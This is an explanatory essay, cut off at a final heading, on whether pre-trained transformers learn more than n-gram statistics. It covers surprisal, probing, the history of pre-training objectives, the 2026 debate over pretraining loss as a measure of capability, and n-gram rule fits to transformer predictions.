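# What pre-trained transformers encode beyond word and n-gram frequencies

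## Frequencies, n-grams and what a language model is trained to do

A language model assigns probabilities to the words of a text based on the words around them. The models behind today's chat assistants are transformers, a type of neural network that researchers designed in 2017 for machine translation and soon applied to most other language tasks. A transformer acquires much of its ability in pre-training. Its developers have it predict each word in a huge amount of ordinary text from the words before it, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right word more likely. They don't label the nouns or supply definitions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on data for a particular job, comes afterwards.

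The resulting networks answer questions, translate and write code, and researchers have tried to find out what they learn from predicting words. One possibility is that a transformer is in effect a very large, well-smoothed table of which words are common and which words follow which. Another is that it also encodes information about how a sentence is structured and what the sentence is about. Most of the terms needed to distinguish these possibilities come from older language models, which were built by counting words and word sequences.

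### Counting words

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a 12-word German title. Common English words are mostly single tokens, so the examples here treat each word as one token.

The simplest statistic about a word is its unigram frequency, which is how often it occurs in a corpus (a body of text), regardless of the words around it. A word that occurs 400 times in a million words has a unigram probability of 0.0004. N-gram statistics add order. An n-gram is a run of n adjacent words, so a bigram is two words and a trigram three, and an n-gram model predicts the last word of the run from the n − 1 before it. Co-occurrence statistics ignore order and record only how often two words appear near each other. *Assessing the Ability of LSTMs to Learn Syntax-Sensitive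 Dependencies* (Linzen, Dupoux and Goldberg, 2016) gives the example of "Paris" and "France". A sentence that begins with one of these words is more likely to contain the other, and a program can learn this while treating the sentence as an unordered list of words.

The probability of a whole text breaks down into next-word predictions by the chain rule, where the bar means "given":

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₘ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × P(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … × P(wₘ | w₁, …, wₘ₋₁)

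This is an identity and assumes nothing about language. The trouble lies in the later factors, because people constantly write new sentences and even the whole web has no usable counts for most long histories. An n-gram model cuts the history short. A bigram model keeps only the last word of it and estimates the probability by division:

P(b | a) = count of "a b" ÷ count of "a"

Researchers usually turn such probabilities into surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability in its context. If the logarithm is base 2, surprisal is measured in bits. A word with probability 1 has a surprisal of 0 bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a sentence is the sum of the surprisals of its words.

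Take an invented corpus of five sentences:

- the cabinet is old
- the cabinet is locked
- the cabinet is here
- the keys are here
- the keys to the cabinet are old

"The" occurs six times, "cabinet" four times, and "keys" and "are" twice each. Some of the bigram probabilities:

| Bigram | Count | Count of first word | Probability | Surprisal (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the cabinet | 4 | 6 | 0.67 | 0.58 |
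| the keys | 2 | 6 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| keys are | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| are here | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| cabinet is | 3 | 4 | 0.75 | 0.42 |
| cabinet are | 1 | 4 | 0.25 | 2.00 |

Every sentence opens with "the", so the first word has a probability of 1, and "the keys are here" has a probability of 1 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. That is 3.58 bits, or about 0.90 per word. Perplexity is 2 raised to the number of bits per word, which is 1.86 here, so the model is about as uncertain at each word as it would be between 1.86 equally likely options. A model that uses only the unigram frequencies of these 23 words needs 12.5 bits for the same sentence, a perplexity of 8.7.

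Those figures make both models look better than they are, because the test sentence comes from the corpus that supplied the counts. *N-gram Language Models* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) reports a test on separate text, with counts from 38 million words of the Wall Street Journal and another 1.5 million words to predict. Perplexity was 962 for the unigram model, 170 for the bigram model and 109 for the trigram model, or about 9.9, 7.4 and 6.8 bits per word. One word of context reduces this by two and a half bits, and a second word by only about 0.6 more.

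### The training objective

Training a transformer means lowering the same quantity. The cross-entropy loss on a text is the average surprisal of its tokens:

L = −(1/m) × Σ log P(wₜ | w₁, …, wₜ₋₁), summed over t = 1, …, m

The logarithm here is usually the natural one, and perplexity is then e to the power L. The loss at each position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Jurafsky and Martin's chapter *Large Language Models* explains that the loss compares the model's probabilities with a "correct" distribution that puts 1 on that token and 0 on all others, so every other term drops out. Gradient descent then shifts all the network's weights (its adjustable numbers) a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Masked language models, of which BERT is the best known, are trained on a slightly different task, restoring hidden tokens from the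 words on both sides.

The loss cannot reach zero on new text, because text is not fully predictable. The lowest possible average loss is the entropy of the source, which is the average surprisal when the predicted probabilities are exactly right.

### The keys to the cabinet

According to the table, "is" follows "cabinet" three times out of four, so a bigram model continues "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" at a probability of 0.75 and "are" at 0.25. The model gives the wrong verb the higher probability even though the corpus contains the correct sentence.

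An English verb agrees with the head of its subject, which is "keys" in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". Linzen and colleagues call "cabinet" an agreement attractor, a noun of the opposite number that stands between the head and the verb. This sentence and the same sentence with "is" form a minimal pair, two sentences that differ in one respect, which makes one acceptable and the other not. Comparing the probabilities a model gives to "are" and "is" is a simple test of whether something in the model tracks the subject.

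Using a longer n-gram helps only in some cases. A 5-gram model predicts each word from the previous four, and "keys to the cabinet" occurs once in its training text, so it correctly predicts "are". But in "the keys to the old cabinet", the last four words never occur in that text. The usual remedy is to back off to a shorter sequence that does have counts, which here gives "cabinet is" again. The number of possible sequences also grows rapidly with n. Shakespeare's works contain 884,647 words with a vocabulary of 29,066, and Jurafsky and Martin put the number of possible four-word sequences from that vocabulary at about 7 × 10¹⁷. No fixed n is enough, because there is no limit to how many words can separate a subject from its verb. In one of Linzen and colleagues' examples, ten words, "on the far right that's quite old and run down", separate the subject "building" from its verb "is".

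Hard cases like these are rare, though. Linzen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether the next verb in a Wikipedia sentence would be singular or plural, and gave it only the common nouns before the verb, in order. Its error rate was just 4.2% overall, but rose to 46.4%, close to chance, when the last noun before the verb was an attractor. So a model can get about 95% of agreement right with almost no information about sentence structure, and a high average score is poor evidence that it has learned grammar. A test of grammar needs to single out the sentences where the last noun before the verb differs in number from the subject.

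In the same study, a recurrent network (an older design that reads one word at a time) trained on next-word prediction did worse than chance on the harder cases. Linzen and colleagues concluded that word prediction alone was not a sufficient signal for learning agreement. That was a fair conclusion about the networks of 2016, but it doesn't necessarily apply to transformers.

### From tokens to a prediction

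A transformer starts by looking up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and adding information about the token's position. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, anywhere from 12 to 96 or more. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Transformers*, describe attention, the central operation in each layer, as at heart a weighted sum. For the token at position i, a left-to-right model computes

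aᵢ = Σ αᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all positions j up to and including i

where the weights αᵢⱼ come from comparing tokens with each other. Each token's vector, multiplied by three matrices that the network learns in training, gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The network scores position j for position i by the dot product of qᵢ and kⱼ, divided by the square root of their length. A function called softmax then turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one. Several such attention "heads" run side by side in a layer, each with its own matrices. The layer adds their output to the token's existing vector, puts the result through a small network that handles each position separately, and adds that output too.

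A token's representation at a given layer is the vector at its position after that layer. In the first layers, this vector mostly reflects the token itself; in later layers, it also carries information from the rest of the context. To predict the next token, the model converts the last position's final vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary and applies softmax again. In a toy example from *Large Language Models*, the text so far is "So long and thanks for" and the vocabulary has four words. Softmax turns scores of 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5 for "all", "the", "your" and "that" into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08.

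In principle, attention can handle the example of the keys and the cabinet. When the model computes its representation at "cabinet", a head can put a large weight on "keys" and carry over the information that it is plural, and the attention formula has no built-in penalty for distance. The architecture allows such a head, but training need not produce one. Svete and Cotterell (2024), in *Transformers Can Represent n-gram Language Models*, prove that a transformer can also reproduce any n-gram model exactly. In one construction it uses n − 1 heads, each fixed on one of the preceding n − 1 words. The proof covers simplified forms of attention but not ordinary softmax attention. Only experiments on trained models can show which kind of solution training finds.

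### A ladder of explanations

It helps to arrange the candidate explanations as a ladder, on which each rung credits the model with richer information than the one below.

| Rung | What the model has to go on | What follows for "The keys to the cabinet …" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Word frequency | How common each word is | "is", the commoner verb form |
| N-grams | The last few words, in order | "is", which often follows "cabinet" |
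| Co-occurrence at a distance | Which words turn up in the same stretch of text | "locked" and "drawer" gain; the verb stays undecided |
| Grammatical structure | Which noun is the subject of which verb | "are" |
| Meaning | What keys and cabinets are, and what the text describes | "are on the table" ahead of "are asleep" |

The rungs overlap. Bigram counts already contain some grammar. Jurafsky and Martin point out, for example, that the word after "to" is usually a verb. Co-occurrence also contains some meaning. "Difficult" and "hard" both appear near "steep hill" and "decision", and according to the distributional hypothesis, which dates from the 1950s, words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Separating nouns from verbs or grouping synonyms together therefore doesn't by itself place a model above the third rung.

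A perfect predictor, one whose loss equals the entropy of the text, may well need to track syntax and facts as well as simpler regularities such as word and n-gram frequencies. Jurafsky and Martin ask what a model could learn from completing "The square root of 4 is" or "The author of 'A Room of One's Own' is". When a verb depends on its subject, or a name depends on a fact, a model can get the probabilities right in general only by tracking that subject or fact. A good but imperfect predictor has less need to do so. Learning a regularity reduces average surprisal in proportion to how often the regularity matters, and the noun experiment suggests that only a few verbs in a hundred depend on structure beyond the order of nouns. A model could therefore reach a very low perplexity mostly by using the simpler regularities.

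It would also be a mistake to conclude that a transformer works by counting because its predictions agree with n-gram counts. A network that tracks grammatical subjects will make the same predictions as one that looks up trigrams on most ordinary sentences. *Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) looks for n-gram rules whose predictions come close to a transformer's, and calls the result a description because one can find a rule that fits each prediction after the fact. To explain the predictions, one would have to know beforehand which rule will fit, and why.

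### Encoded, used, and explanatory

A transformer's predictions reveal only part of what it encodes, so researchers also examine its representations. The most common tool is the probe, a small model, often a linear classifier. Researchers train it to predict a chosen property, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, from the transformer's representation of a token, while keeping the transformer fixed. If the probe succeeds on sentences it wasn't trained on, the representations encode the property in the sense that a probe can recover it from them.

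Probing results need controls. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, reviews studies in which probes recovered a good deal of information from networks with random weights, and others in which the probe had memorised its training words. One control retrains the probe with arbitrary labels on the words and subtracts the resulting score from the original one; the difference is called selectivity. Correlated properties are harder to control for. Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Decodability*, imagine a probe that identifies a word's grammatical category with 85% accuracy. Many words almost always belong to one category, so the probe may only be recognising the word.

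Shen and colleagues address this by reversing the regression. They reconstruct the representations from known features, then drop one set of features and measure how much worse the reconstruction gets. In BERT and several speech models, syntactic and lexical features each contributed something the other did not. This is some evidence that the representations encode structure beyond word identity, but the syntactic features included word position and sentence length, which are not grammatical in any strong sense.

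A model may not use everything it encodes. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that a representation can hold "leftover" information from earlier processing that no later step uses. Belinkov describes a control in which a property had the same value in every training example, which made it useless for the model's task, yet probes could still recover it. To show that a model uses a representation, an experimenter has to alter it and see whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) did this with transformers that count objects in images, and found that what probes could recover did not match what affected the answer. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the tokens covering the objects, but replacing those representations no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, replacement flipped the answer, although probes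 recovered little there.

Many studies compare a model with human judgements of sentences, the time readers spend on each word, or recordings of brain activity. A model may encode syntax and match people on one of these measures without the syntax contributing to the match. For instance, people read common words faster, so a model that encoded only word frequency would already predict part of their reading times. To credit grammar, a researcher has to show that the match weakens without the grammatical information, or that grammar still improves the prediction after frequency and other simple measures are included. Even if grammatical information contributes to the match, the model may not use it. Comparisons with the brain typically fit a linear mapping from a model's representations to the recorded activity, and this mapping, like a probe, can draw on information that the model encodes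 but does not use.

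## How next-word prediction became a general pre-training task

Researchers studied text prediction for more than sixty years before anyone proposed it as preparation for other language tasks. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used it to measure how much information English contains. He had a subject guess a passage one character at a time, trying each character until the guess was right. In one passage of 102 characters, the first guess was right 79 times. A second person who guessed in exactly the same way could rebuild the passage from the number of tries at each position. The list of numbers therefore contains the same information as the text, but it takes up far fewer bits because most of the numbers are ones. Shannon estimated from such experiments that the entropy of English is between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter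 for a reader who can see the previous 100 letters. It would be 4.7 bits if all 26 letters were equally likely.

Shannon attributed the subjects' success to what speakers implicitly know about their language, including its words, idioms and grammar. The later case for pre-training is that if good prediction draws on knowledge of a language, a model might acquire that knowledge by practising prediction.

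For decades the practical use of language models was narrower. In the 1970s Frederick Jelinek's group at IBM built speech recognisers that searched for the word sequence W with the highest value of

P(recording | W) × P(W)

The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound, and a language model supplies the second. "The keys are here" and "the keys are hear" fit a recording equally well, so the choice between them depends on the language model. The group used trigram counts for the language model and introduced perplexity as a measure of how hard a recognition task was. A table of trigram counts works well in a speech recogniser, but a program for sorting film reviews, for example, could reuse little of it.

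### From word vectors to whole networks

*A Neural Probabilistic Language Model* (Bengio, Ducharme, Vincent and colleagues, 2003) replaced the table with a neural network. The network looks up a learned vector for each of the preceding few words, joins these vectors and computes a probability for every possible next word. Words that occur in similar contexts end up with similar vectors, so training on "The cat is walking in the bedroom" raises the probability of "A dog was running in a room", even if none of the second sentence's longer n-grams occur in the corpus. On the Brown corpus, about a million words of American English, the network reached a test perplexity of 252, against 312 for the best n-gram model. On a larger news corpus the gap was smaller, 109 against 117.

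In 2013 a program called word2vec dropped most of the language model and kept a way of learning the word vectors that took little computation. For several years, researchers routinely used such vectors as the first layer of networks for other tasks. *NLP's ImageNet moment has arrived*, a 2018 essay by Sebastian Ruder in The Gradient, puts the usual gain at two or three percentage points where labelled data was scarce. The rest of the network still started from random numbers, so it had to learn from the labelled examples how words combine.

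Dai and Le (2015), in *Semi-supervised Sequence Learning*, trained a recurrent network to predict the next word, then used the whole network's weights as the starting point for a classifier. On film reviews, the classifier's error rate was 13.5% when it started from random weights, 10.0% with word2vec vectors, and 7.6% when it started from the language model. Starting from a network trained to read a text and reproduce it lowered the error rate slightly further, to 7.2%. The experiment was good evidence for pre-training, but it didn't show that next-word prediction was the best way to do it.

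It also left open whether one pre-trained model could serve many tasks. In 2018, three systems showed that it could. ELMo, by Peters and colleagues, combined a left-to-right and a right-to-left recurrent language model, kept both fixed, and passed a weighted mix of their layers to a separate network for each task. This raised a strong system's score on SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia paragraphs, from 81.1 to 85.8. Howard and Ruder's ULMFiT fine-tuned the language model itself, first on unlabelled text from the target task and then on labelled examples. With 100 labelled examples, it could match a network trained from scratch on up to 100 times as many. The third system, OpenAI's GPT, was the only one that used a transformer.

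### GPT as a worked case

Radford, Narasimhan, Salimans and colleagues described GPT, a 12-layer transformer that reads up to 512 tokens at a time, in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* (2018). They first trained it to predict the next token in about 7,000 unpublished books.

The second stage uses labelled examples, each a text x₁, …, xₘ with a correct answer y. The final vector at the last token goes through one new linear layer and a softmax, which gives a probability for each possible answer. The task loss on an example is

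L_task = −log P(y | x₁, …, xₘ)

and fine-tuning minimises a combination of the two losses:

L = L_task + λ × L_LM, with λ = 0.5

The second term trains the model to keep predicting the words of the labelled texts while it learns to predict their labels. Tasks that involve two sentences need no new architecture. To decide whether one sentence follows from another, the model reads them as one sequence, separated by a marker. GPT beat the best earlier results on 9 of the 12 tasks it was tested on. Many of those earlier results had come from systems designed for the specific task.

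Radford and colleagues removed parts of the procedure and measured the scores again to find out where the improvement came from. The table gives the average over eight tasks and separate scores for four of them. These four are CoLA (whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable), STS-B (how similar two sentences are in meaning), and MNLI and RTE (whether one sentence follows from another).

| Version | Average | CoLA | STS-B | MNLI | RTE |
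| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full procedure | 74.7 | 45.4 | 82.0 | 81.8 | 56.0 |
| No language-model loss in fine-tuning | 75.0 | 47.9 | 83.2 | 81.1 | 54.4 |
| No pre-training | 59.9 | 18.9 | 30.9 | 75.7 | 53.8 |
| Recurrent network, with pre-training | 69.1 | 30.3 | 71.8 | 73.7 | 54.6 |

Pre-training raised the average score by 14.8 points, and using a transformer instead of a recurrent network raised it by 5.6. The combined loss gave no overall improvement, but it did help on some tasks, mainly those with a lot of labelled data.

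The gain from pre-training varied widely across tasks. It was about 51 points on sentence similarity and 26 on acceptability, which have only a few thousand labelled examples, but 6 on MNLI, which has almost 400,000. It was only 2 on RTE, which also has few labels, so a shortage of labels can't fully explain the differences. The baseline network also had no pre-training, and learning which words appear in similar contexts would by itself help a lot with judging whether two sentences mean similar things. The acceptability result is better evidence that pre-training transferred something about grammar, but n-gram statistics can help there too.

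Radford and colleagues also tried GPT on some tasks before any fine-tuning. For sentiment, they added the word "very" to the end of a review and checked whether the model gave "positive" or "negative" the higher probability. Performance on such tests rose steadily during pre-training, which suggested that the model was learning some of what the tasks required just from predicting words.

### Masking, and then prompting

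GPT's representation of a token can only contain information from the text up to that token, which is a disadvantage when the whole text is available. BERT, which Devlin, Chang, Lee and colleagues at Google released later in 2018, removes this restriction by changing the training task. It selects 15% of the tokens and trains the model to predict only those. It replaces 80% of the selected tokens with a mask symbol and 10% with random tokens, and leaves the other 10% unchanged. Not all of them are masked because texts in later tasks contain no mask symbols, so the model must also learn useful representations of ordinary words.

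Devlin and colleagues compared masked and left-to-right training using the same data and architecture. The left-to-right model scored 77.8 on SQuAD, against 87.9 for the masked model, but the gap on MNLI was under two points (82.1 against 83.9). Masked training also has drawbacks. Only about one token in seven contributes to the loss. The resulting model cannot use the chain rule to compute a text's probability, and it is awkward to generate text with.

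OpenAI stayed with next-token prediction and made the model bigger. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu, Child and colleagues, 2019) described GPT-2, which had 1.5 billion parameters and was trained on about eight million web pages. Instead of fine-tuning the model, the team phrased each task as a text to continue. To get a summary, for example, they put "TL;DR:" after an article, because people on the web write that before a summary. The results were often poor, but well above chance on several tasks for which GPT-2 had no labelled training set.

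GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, made this practical. In *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues (2020) described the task in the prompt, the text that the model continues, and sometimes added a few solved examples, without changing the model's weights. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with up to 64. On a test of whether a word has the same sense in two sentences, it scored 49.4% even with examples, which is no better than guessing. Next-token prediction had been a first stage of training, but GPT-2 and GPT-3 also used it to do the tasks themselves.

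### Why should predicting words teach anything else?

Ruder's essay argues for next-word prediction using the unfinished sentence "The service was poor, but the food was". A model that has only memorised which adjectives go with food can narrow the next word to a few dozen candidates. To give "delicious" a higher probability than "awful", it also has to account for the contrast introduced by "but" and the negative meaning of "poor". The same reasoning applies to verbs that depend on a distant subject, names that depend on a fact, and pronouns, whose referents the model has to identify.

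Next-word prediction was also practical because the text itself supplies the right answers, so nobody has to label the training data. In 2018 the largest hand-labelled collection of sentence pairs for inference had 570,000 examples, while a language model could learn from as much text as anyone could collect. Hand-labelled data also contains shortcuts that models can exploit. According to The Gradient, a classifier could get about 67% of those 570,000 pairs right from the second sentence alone, because the people who wrote these sentences tended to produce contradictions by adding a negation.

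The essay concedes that word prediction is only a proxy for understanding, and that common sense may be hard to learn from text alone. The argument holds in full only for a perfect predictor. It also applies to tasks other than word prediction, since a translation system needs to find subjects and referents too.

Zhang and Bowman tested that last point in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (2018). They trained the same type of recurrent network on four tasks, using the same amount and genre of text for each: predicting words, translating, reproducing the input sentence, and generating the sentences next to it. They then froze the networks and trained classifiers to read two properties of each word from them: its part of speech and its "supertag", a detailed label for how the word combines with those around it. The language models did best on both, even with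 relatively little training text.

This is good evidence that word prediction is an efficient way to get syntactic information into a network, but the same study also found a problem with using classifiers to measure that information. Networks with random weights also did strikingly well when the classifiers had plenty of labelled examples, and fell behind only when there were few. Zhang and Bowman's explanation was that a random network largely preserves the identity of nearby words, and a classifier with enough data can memorise which combinations of words go with which label.

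Alajrami and Aletras (2022), in *How does the pre-training objective affect what large language models learn*, questioned this argument. They trained BERT models on the same 2.7 billion tokens with five objectives. Two of them, restoring masked words and detecting which words had been shuffled or replaced, were linguistically sensible. The other three would make little sense to a person: predicting only the first character of the masked word, the sum of the word's character codes modulo 5, or a label from 0 to 4 that the researchers had assigned at random.

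The table below shows some of their results for the largest models. GLUE is a collection of language tasks for fine-tuning that includes those in the GPT comparison. The last three columns give the accuracy of probes for whether the subject is singular or plural, whether two neighbouring words have been swapped, and whether a noun or verb has been replaced with another. The untrained model comes from an earlier study.

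| Objective | GLUE average | CoLA | Subject number | Swapped neighbours | Replaced word |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Restore masked word | 79.8 | 52.8 | 87.4 | 86.5 | 61.7 |
| Detect altered words | 79.8 | 55.8 | 88.7 | 91.3 | 59.6 |
| First character | 76.7 | 44.5 | 88.9 | 85.0 | 56.5 |
| Character-code sum | 75.2 | 42.0 | 89.1 | 82.7 | 54.0 |
| Random label | 56.4 | 15.1 | 74.3 | 68.9 | 50.4 |
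| No training | – | – | 67.4 | 50.1 | 50.6 |

Probes correctly identify whether the subject is singular or plural slightly more often in the model trained to predict character sums than in the one trained to predict words. Alajrami and Aletras concluded that the pre-training objective matters less than the data and model size, and that models may mainly learn which words occur together. Other researchers have investigated the second idea by pre-training models on shuffled text.

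The first conclusion looks too strong, because two of the strange objectives are indirect forms of word prediction. Suppose the masked word in "The keys to the cabinet [mask] here" is "are". Its character codes add up to 312, which leaves 2 when divided by 5; those of "is" add up to 220, which leaves 0. The two words also start with different letters. To do well on either objective, a model must work out from the context which words are likely, so tracking the subject helps it much as it helps an ordinary masked model. It gets less information from each example, at most 2.3 bits with five labels. The models also differ more on other tests than they do in the subject-number column. On CoLA, the masked-word model is about 11 points ahead of the character-sum model, and on replaced words, which is partly a test of meaning, the probe scores fall from 61.7 to 54.0.

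The random labels are a better control, and in the largest models they led to much worse results. But in a smaller, eight-layer model, the version trained on random labels scored highest of all five on whether the object is singular or plural, at 85.7%. Because the labels have no connection to the text, training on them shouldn't teach a model about objects or even co-occurrence. The high score therefore suggests that the probes, each trained on 100,000 sentences, learned much of the task themselves, as Zhang and Bowman's classifiers did with random networks.

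### The objective in 2026

Next-token prediction is still the standard first stage for large language models. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, describes the usual recipe in terms that would fit the first GPT. The biggest change is in later training, where developers now use extensive reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and programming tasks and gets rewards for good results.

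Masked training is now used mainly for smaller search and classification models. *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard, Faysse and colleagues, 2025) compared it with next-token training in 38 models of up to a billion parameters, trained under matched conditions. Masked training generally gave better results on tasks that use a model's representations, but next-token models learned more from limited data and were more stable to fine-tune. For a fixed amount of computation, next-token training followed by masked training did best. *Seq vs Seq* (Weller, Ricci, Marone and colleagues, 2025) found a similar split in paired models that shared data and design. A masked model with 400 million parameters beat a next-token model with a billion on MNLI, a classification task, and the reverse held for generating text. The training objective therefore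 affects how accessible different information is in a network, so a probing result for BERT may not apply to a GPT-style model.

In November 2026 the loss itself came into dispute. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed it as a common measure of progress across AI companies. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, described modern AI as mostly harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a "compressor (or, equivalently, predictor)" on a very large body of data. The equivalence goes back to Shannon's second guesser. If the sender and receiver have the same model, each token takes only about as many bits to send as its surprisal, so a lower loss means a shorter message. Pass (2026), in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*, proves a precise version of this equivalence. Anyone with a next-token predictor can build a compressor that preserves the order of its inputs,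 and vice versa, with an additive loss of at most 2.

*OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) reports that Pachocki proposed safety limits tied to the loss. Companies would agree not to pass each limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. He argued that ordinary benchmarks stop being useful as models improve, while perplexity has stayed informative. GPT-4 had a loss of about 0.91, and productive step-by-step reasoning appeared at around that level. Losses below 0.8 came with major advances in mathematics and cybersecurity. Independent work also supports a connection between loss and ability. Huang and colleagues (2024), cited by Pass, found that how well models compress text correlates strongly with their scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks.

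OpenAI measured these losses on held-out code from its own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the evaluation group METR, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The slow period is a problem for using loss as a general measure of capability. The blogger thezvi (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses, although GPT-5.2 was far more capable.

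In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives three objections to a limit on pre-training loss. The first is that loss, though an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pre-training, does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. A column by 极客慢生活 (2026), *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？*, gives the figures from Kaplan's post. OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all have losses between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, 0.876, but scores only 137, so a limit on loss would have stopped it before the more capable o3. *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports the other two objections. A company could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, and a limit on pre-training alone would push companies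 towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier.

These figures show that we can't infer a model's abilities from its loss. The loss is an average over one collection of text, and it doesn't identify which regularities the model learned in order to lower it. The figures don't show that pre-training contributes little, because the three models with nearly the same loss may well have started from similar pre-trained networks, and reinforcement learning may have made use of what was already in them.

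Comparing loss across companies is even harder, because the loss per token depends on how the tokenizer divides the text. If the total loss on a passage is 600 bits, the loss per token is 2.4 bits when the tokenizer produces 250 tokens and 3 bits when it produces 200. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that Anthropic and OpenAI also use different test data, so only the shapes of their curves are comparable. Tokenization may also affect comparisons within OpenAI's own curve, since the company changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi reports a concern that the figures may not correct for the change.

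The next-token loss of OpenAI's models began to fall much faster in 2026, but two general indices of ability show no similar acceleration. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes METR's hypothesis for this gap, which is that models differ in how well they use multiple output tokens. The loss scores one token at a time, always after a stretch of real text, but a model that reasons its way to an answer has to build on hundreds or thousands of tokens that it wrote itself.

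## How far n-gram counts reproduce a transformer's predictions

A table of two- or three-word counts predicts text poorly compared with a transformer, so a fair comparison has to use the same counts in richer ways. Nguyen built a family of rules that can keep each word of the context, drop it as though it weren't there, or marginalise it, which means leaving a gap that any word can fill. For the context "the tired dog", a rule that marginalises "tired" pools the counts for "the tired dog", "the brown dog" and every other "the … dog" in the training text.

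If C is the context and C′ is what the rule leaves of it, the rule gives token t the probability

R(t | C) = count of "C′ t" ÷ count of "C′" followed by any token

An ordinary n-gram model is the special case that keeps the last n − 1 words and drops the rest. Take again the five-sentence corpus about the cabinet and the keys, and the context "keys to the old cabinet", which never occurs in it:

| Rule | What it looks up | Occurrences | Prediction |
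| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keep every word | keys to the old cabinet | 0 | none |
| Keep only "cabinet" | cabinet | 4 | "is" 0.75, "are" 0.25 |
| Keep only "keys" | keys | 2 | "are" 0.5, "to" 0.5 |
| Drop "old", keep the rest | keys to the cabinet | 1 | "are" 1 |
| Drop "old", marginalise "to" and "the" | keys … … cabinet | 1 | "are" 1 |

Backing off to a shorter sequence gave the wrong verb here, but a rule that skips the adjective gets it right. To find the rule that best matches a transformer's output, Nguyen measures the distance between the two sets of probabilities:

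d(p, q) = ½ × Σ |p(t) − q(t)|, summed over all tokens t

This distance is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they share no possible token. Suppose a transformer gives "are" a probability of 0.9 and "is" a probability of 0.1. The transformer's prediction is 0.1 away from the rule that drops "old" and 0.65 away from the rule that keeps only "cabinet", so the rule that drops "old" is the best match.

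Nguyen trained a 160-million-parameter transformer on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories generated by GPT-4, and a 1.4-billion-parameter one on Wikipedia. The n-gram rules used counts from the same training text and up to seven tokens of context. In a held-out story containing "Roxy loved to climb", the transformer's top guess after "to" was "play". The best rule, which counted the tokens that followed a full stop, any word and then "loved to", also had "play" as its top guess. The table shows how often the top guesses matched on held-out text.

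| Rules available | TinyStories (%) | Wikipedia (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One fixed rule: the longest run of final words that has counts | 56.7 | 43.9 |
| Best run of final words, of any length | 65.2 | 52.7 |
| Best rule that keeps or drops words | 71.2 | 59.0 |
| Best rule that keeps, drops or marginalises words | 78.9 | 67.7 |

### The best rule, chosen afterwards

The figures of 79% and 68% depend on picking the closest of several hundred rules after the transformer has made its prediction. A second transformer that hasn't learned agreement might give "is" a probability of 0.7 and "are" 0.3 after "keys to the old cabinet". Its prediction would be only 0.05 away from that of the rule that keeps just "cabinet", so it would also count as well described, even though it favors the wrong verb. The method can therefore describe both a model that has learned the grammar and one that hasn't,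 using a different rule for each.

If there were one rule for every token in the vocabulary, each predicting its token with certainty, some rule would always share the transformer's top guess. To check for this, Nguyen also measured the distance between the rules' predictions and the transformer's. On TinyStories, the larger family of rules does fit better, with the average distance falling from 0.466 for the fixed rule to 0.274 for the best rule of any kind, but that still leaves more than a quarter of the probability on different tokens. Only the fixed rule in the top row could have been chosen before seeing the transformer's output, and its top guess matches the transformer's about half the time.

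Nguyen trained five transformers on the same stories in different orders. Their predictions were nearly identical for some contexts but not for others. Where the models agreed, a simple rule usually came close to their predictions, even if the context was rare. Agreement between the models therefore suggests that some rule will fit, but not which one.

The agreement score also seems insensitive to what larger models learn. As the size of TinyStories models increased from 160 million to 1.4 billion parameters, their loss fell from 1.43 to 1.22, but their agreement with the best rule stayed at about 78%.

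### One formula for every word

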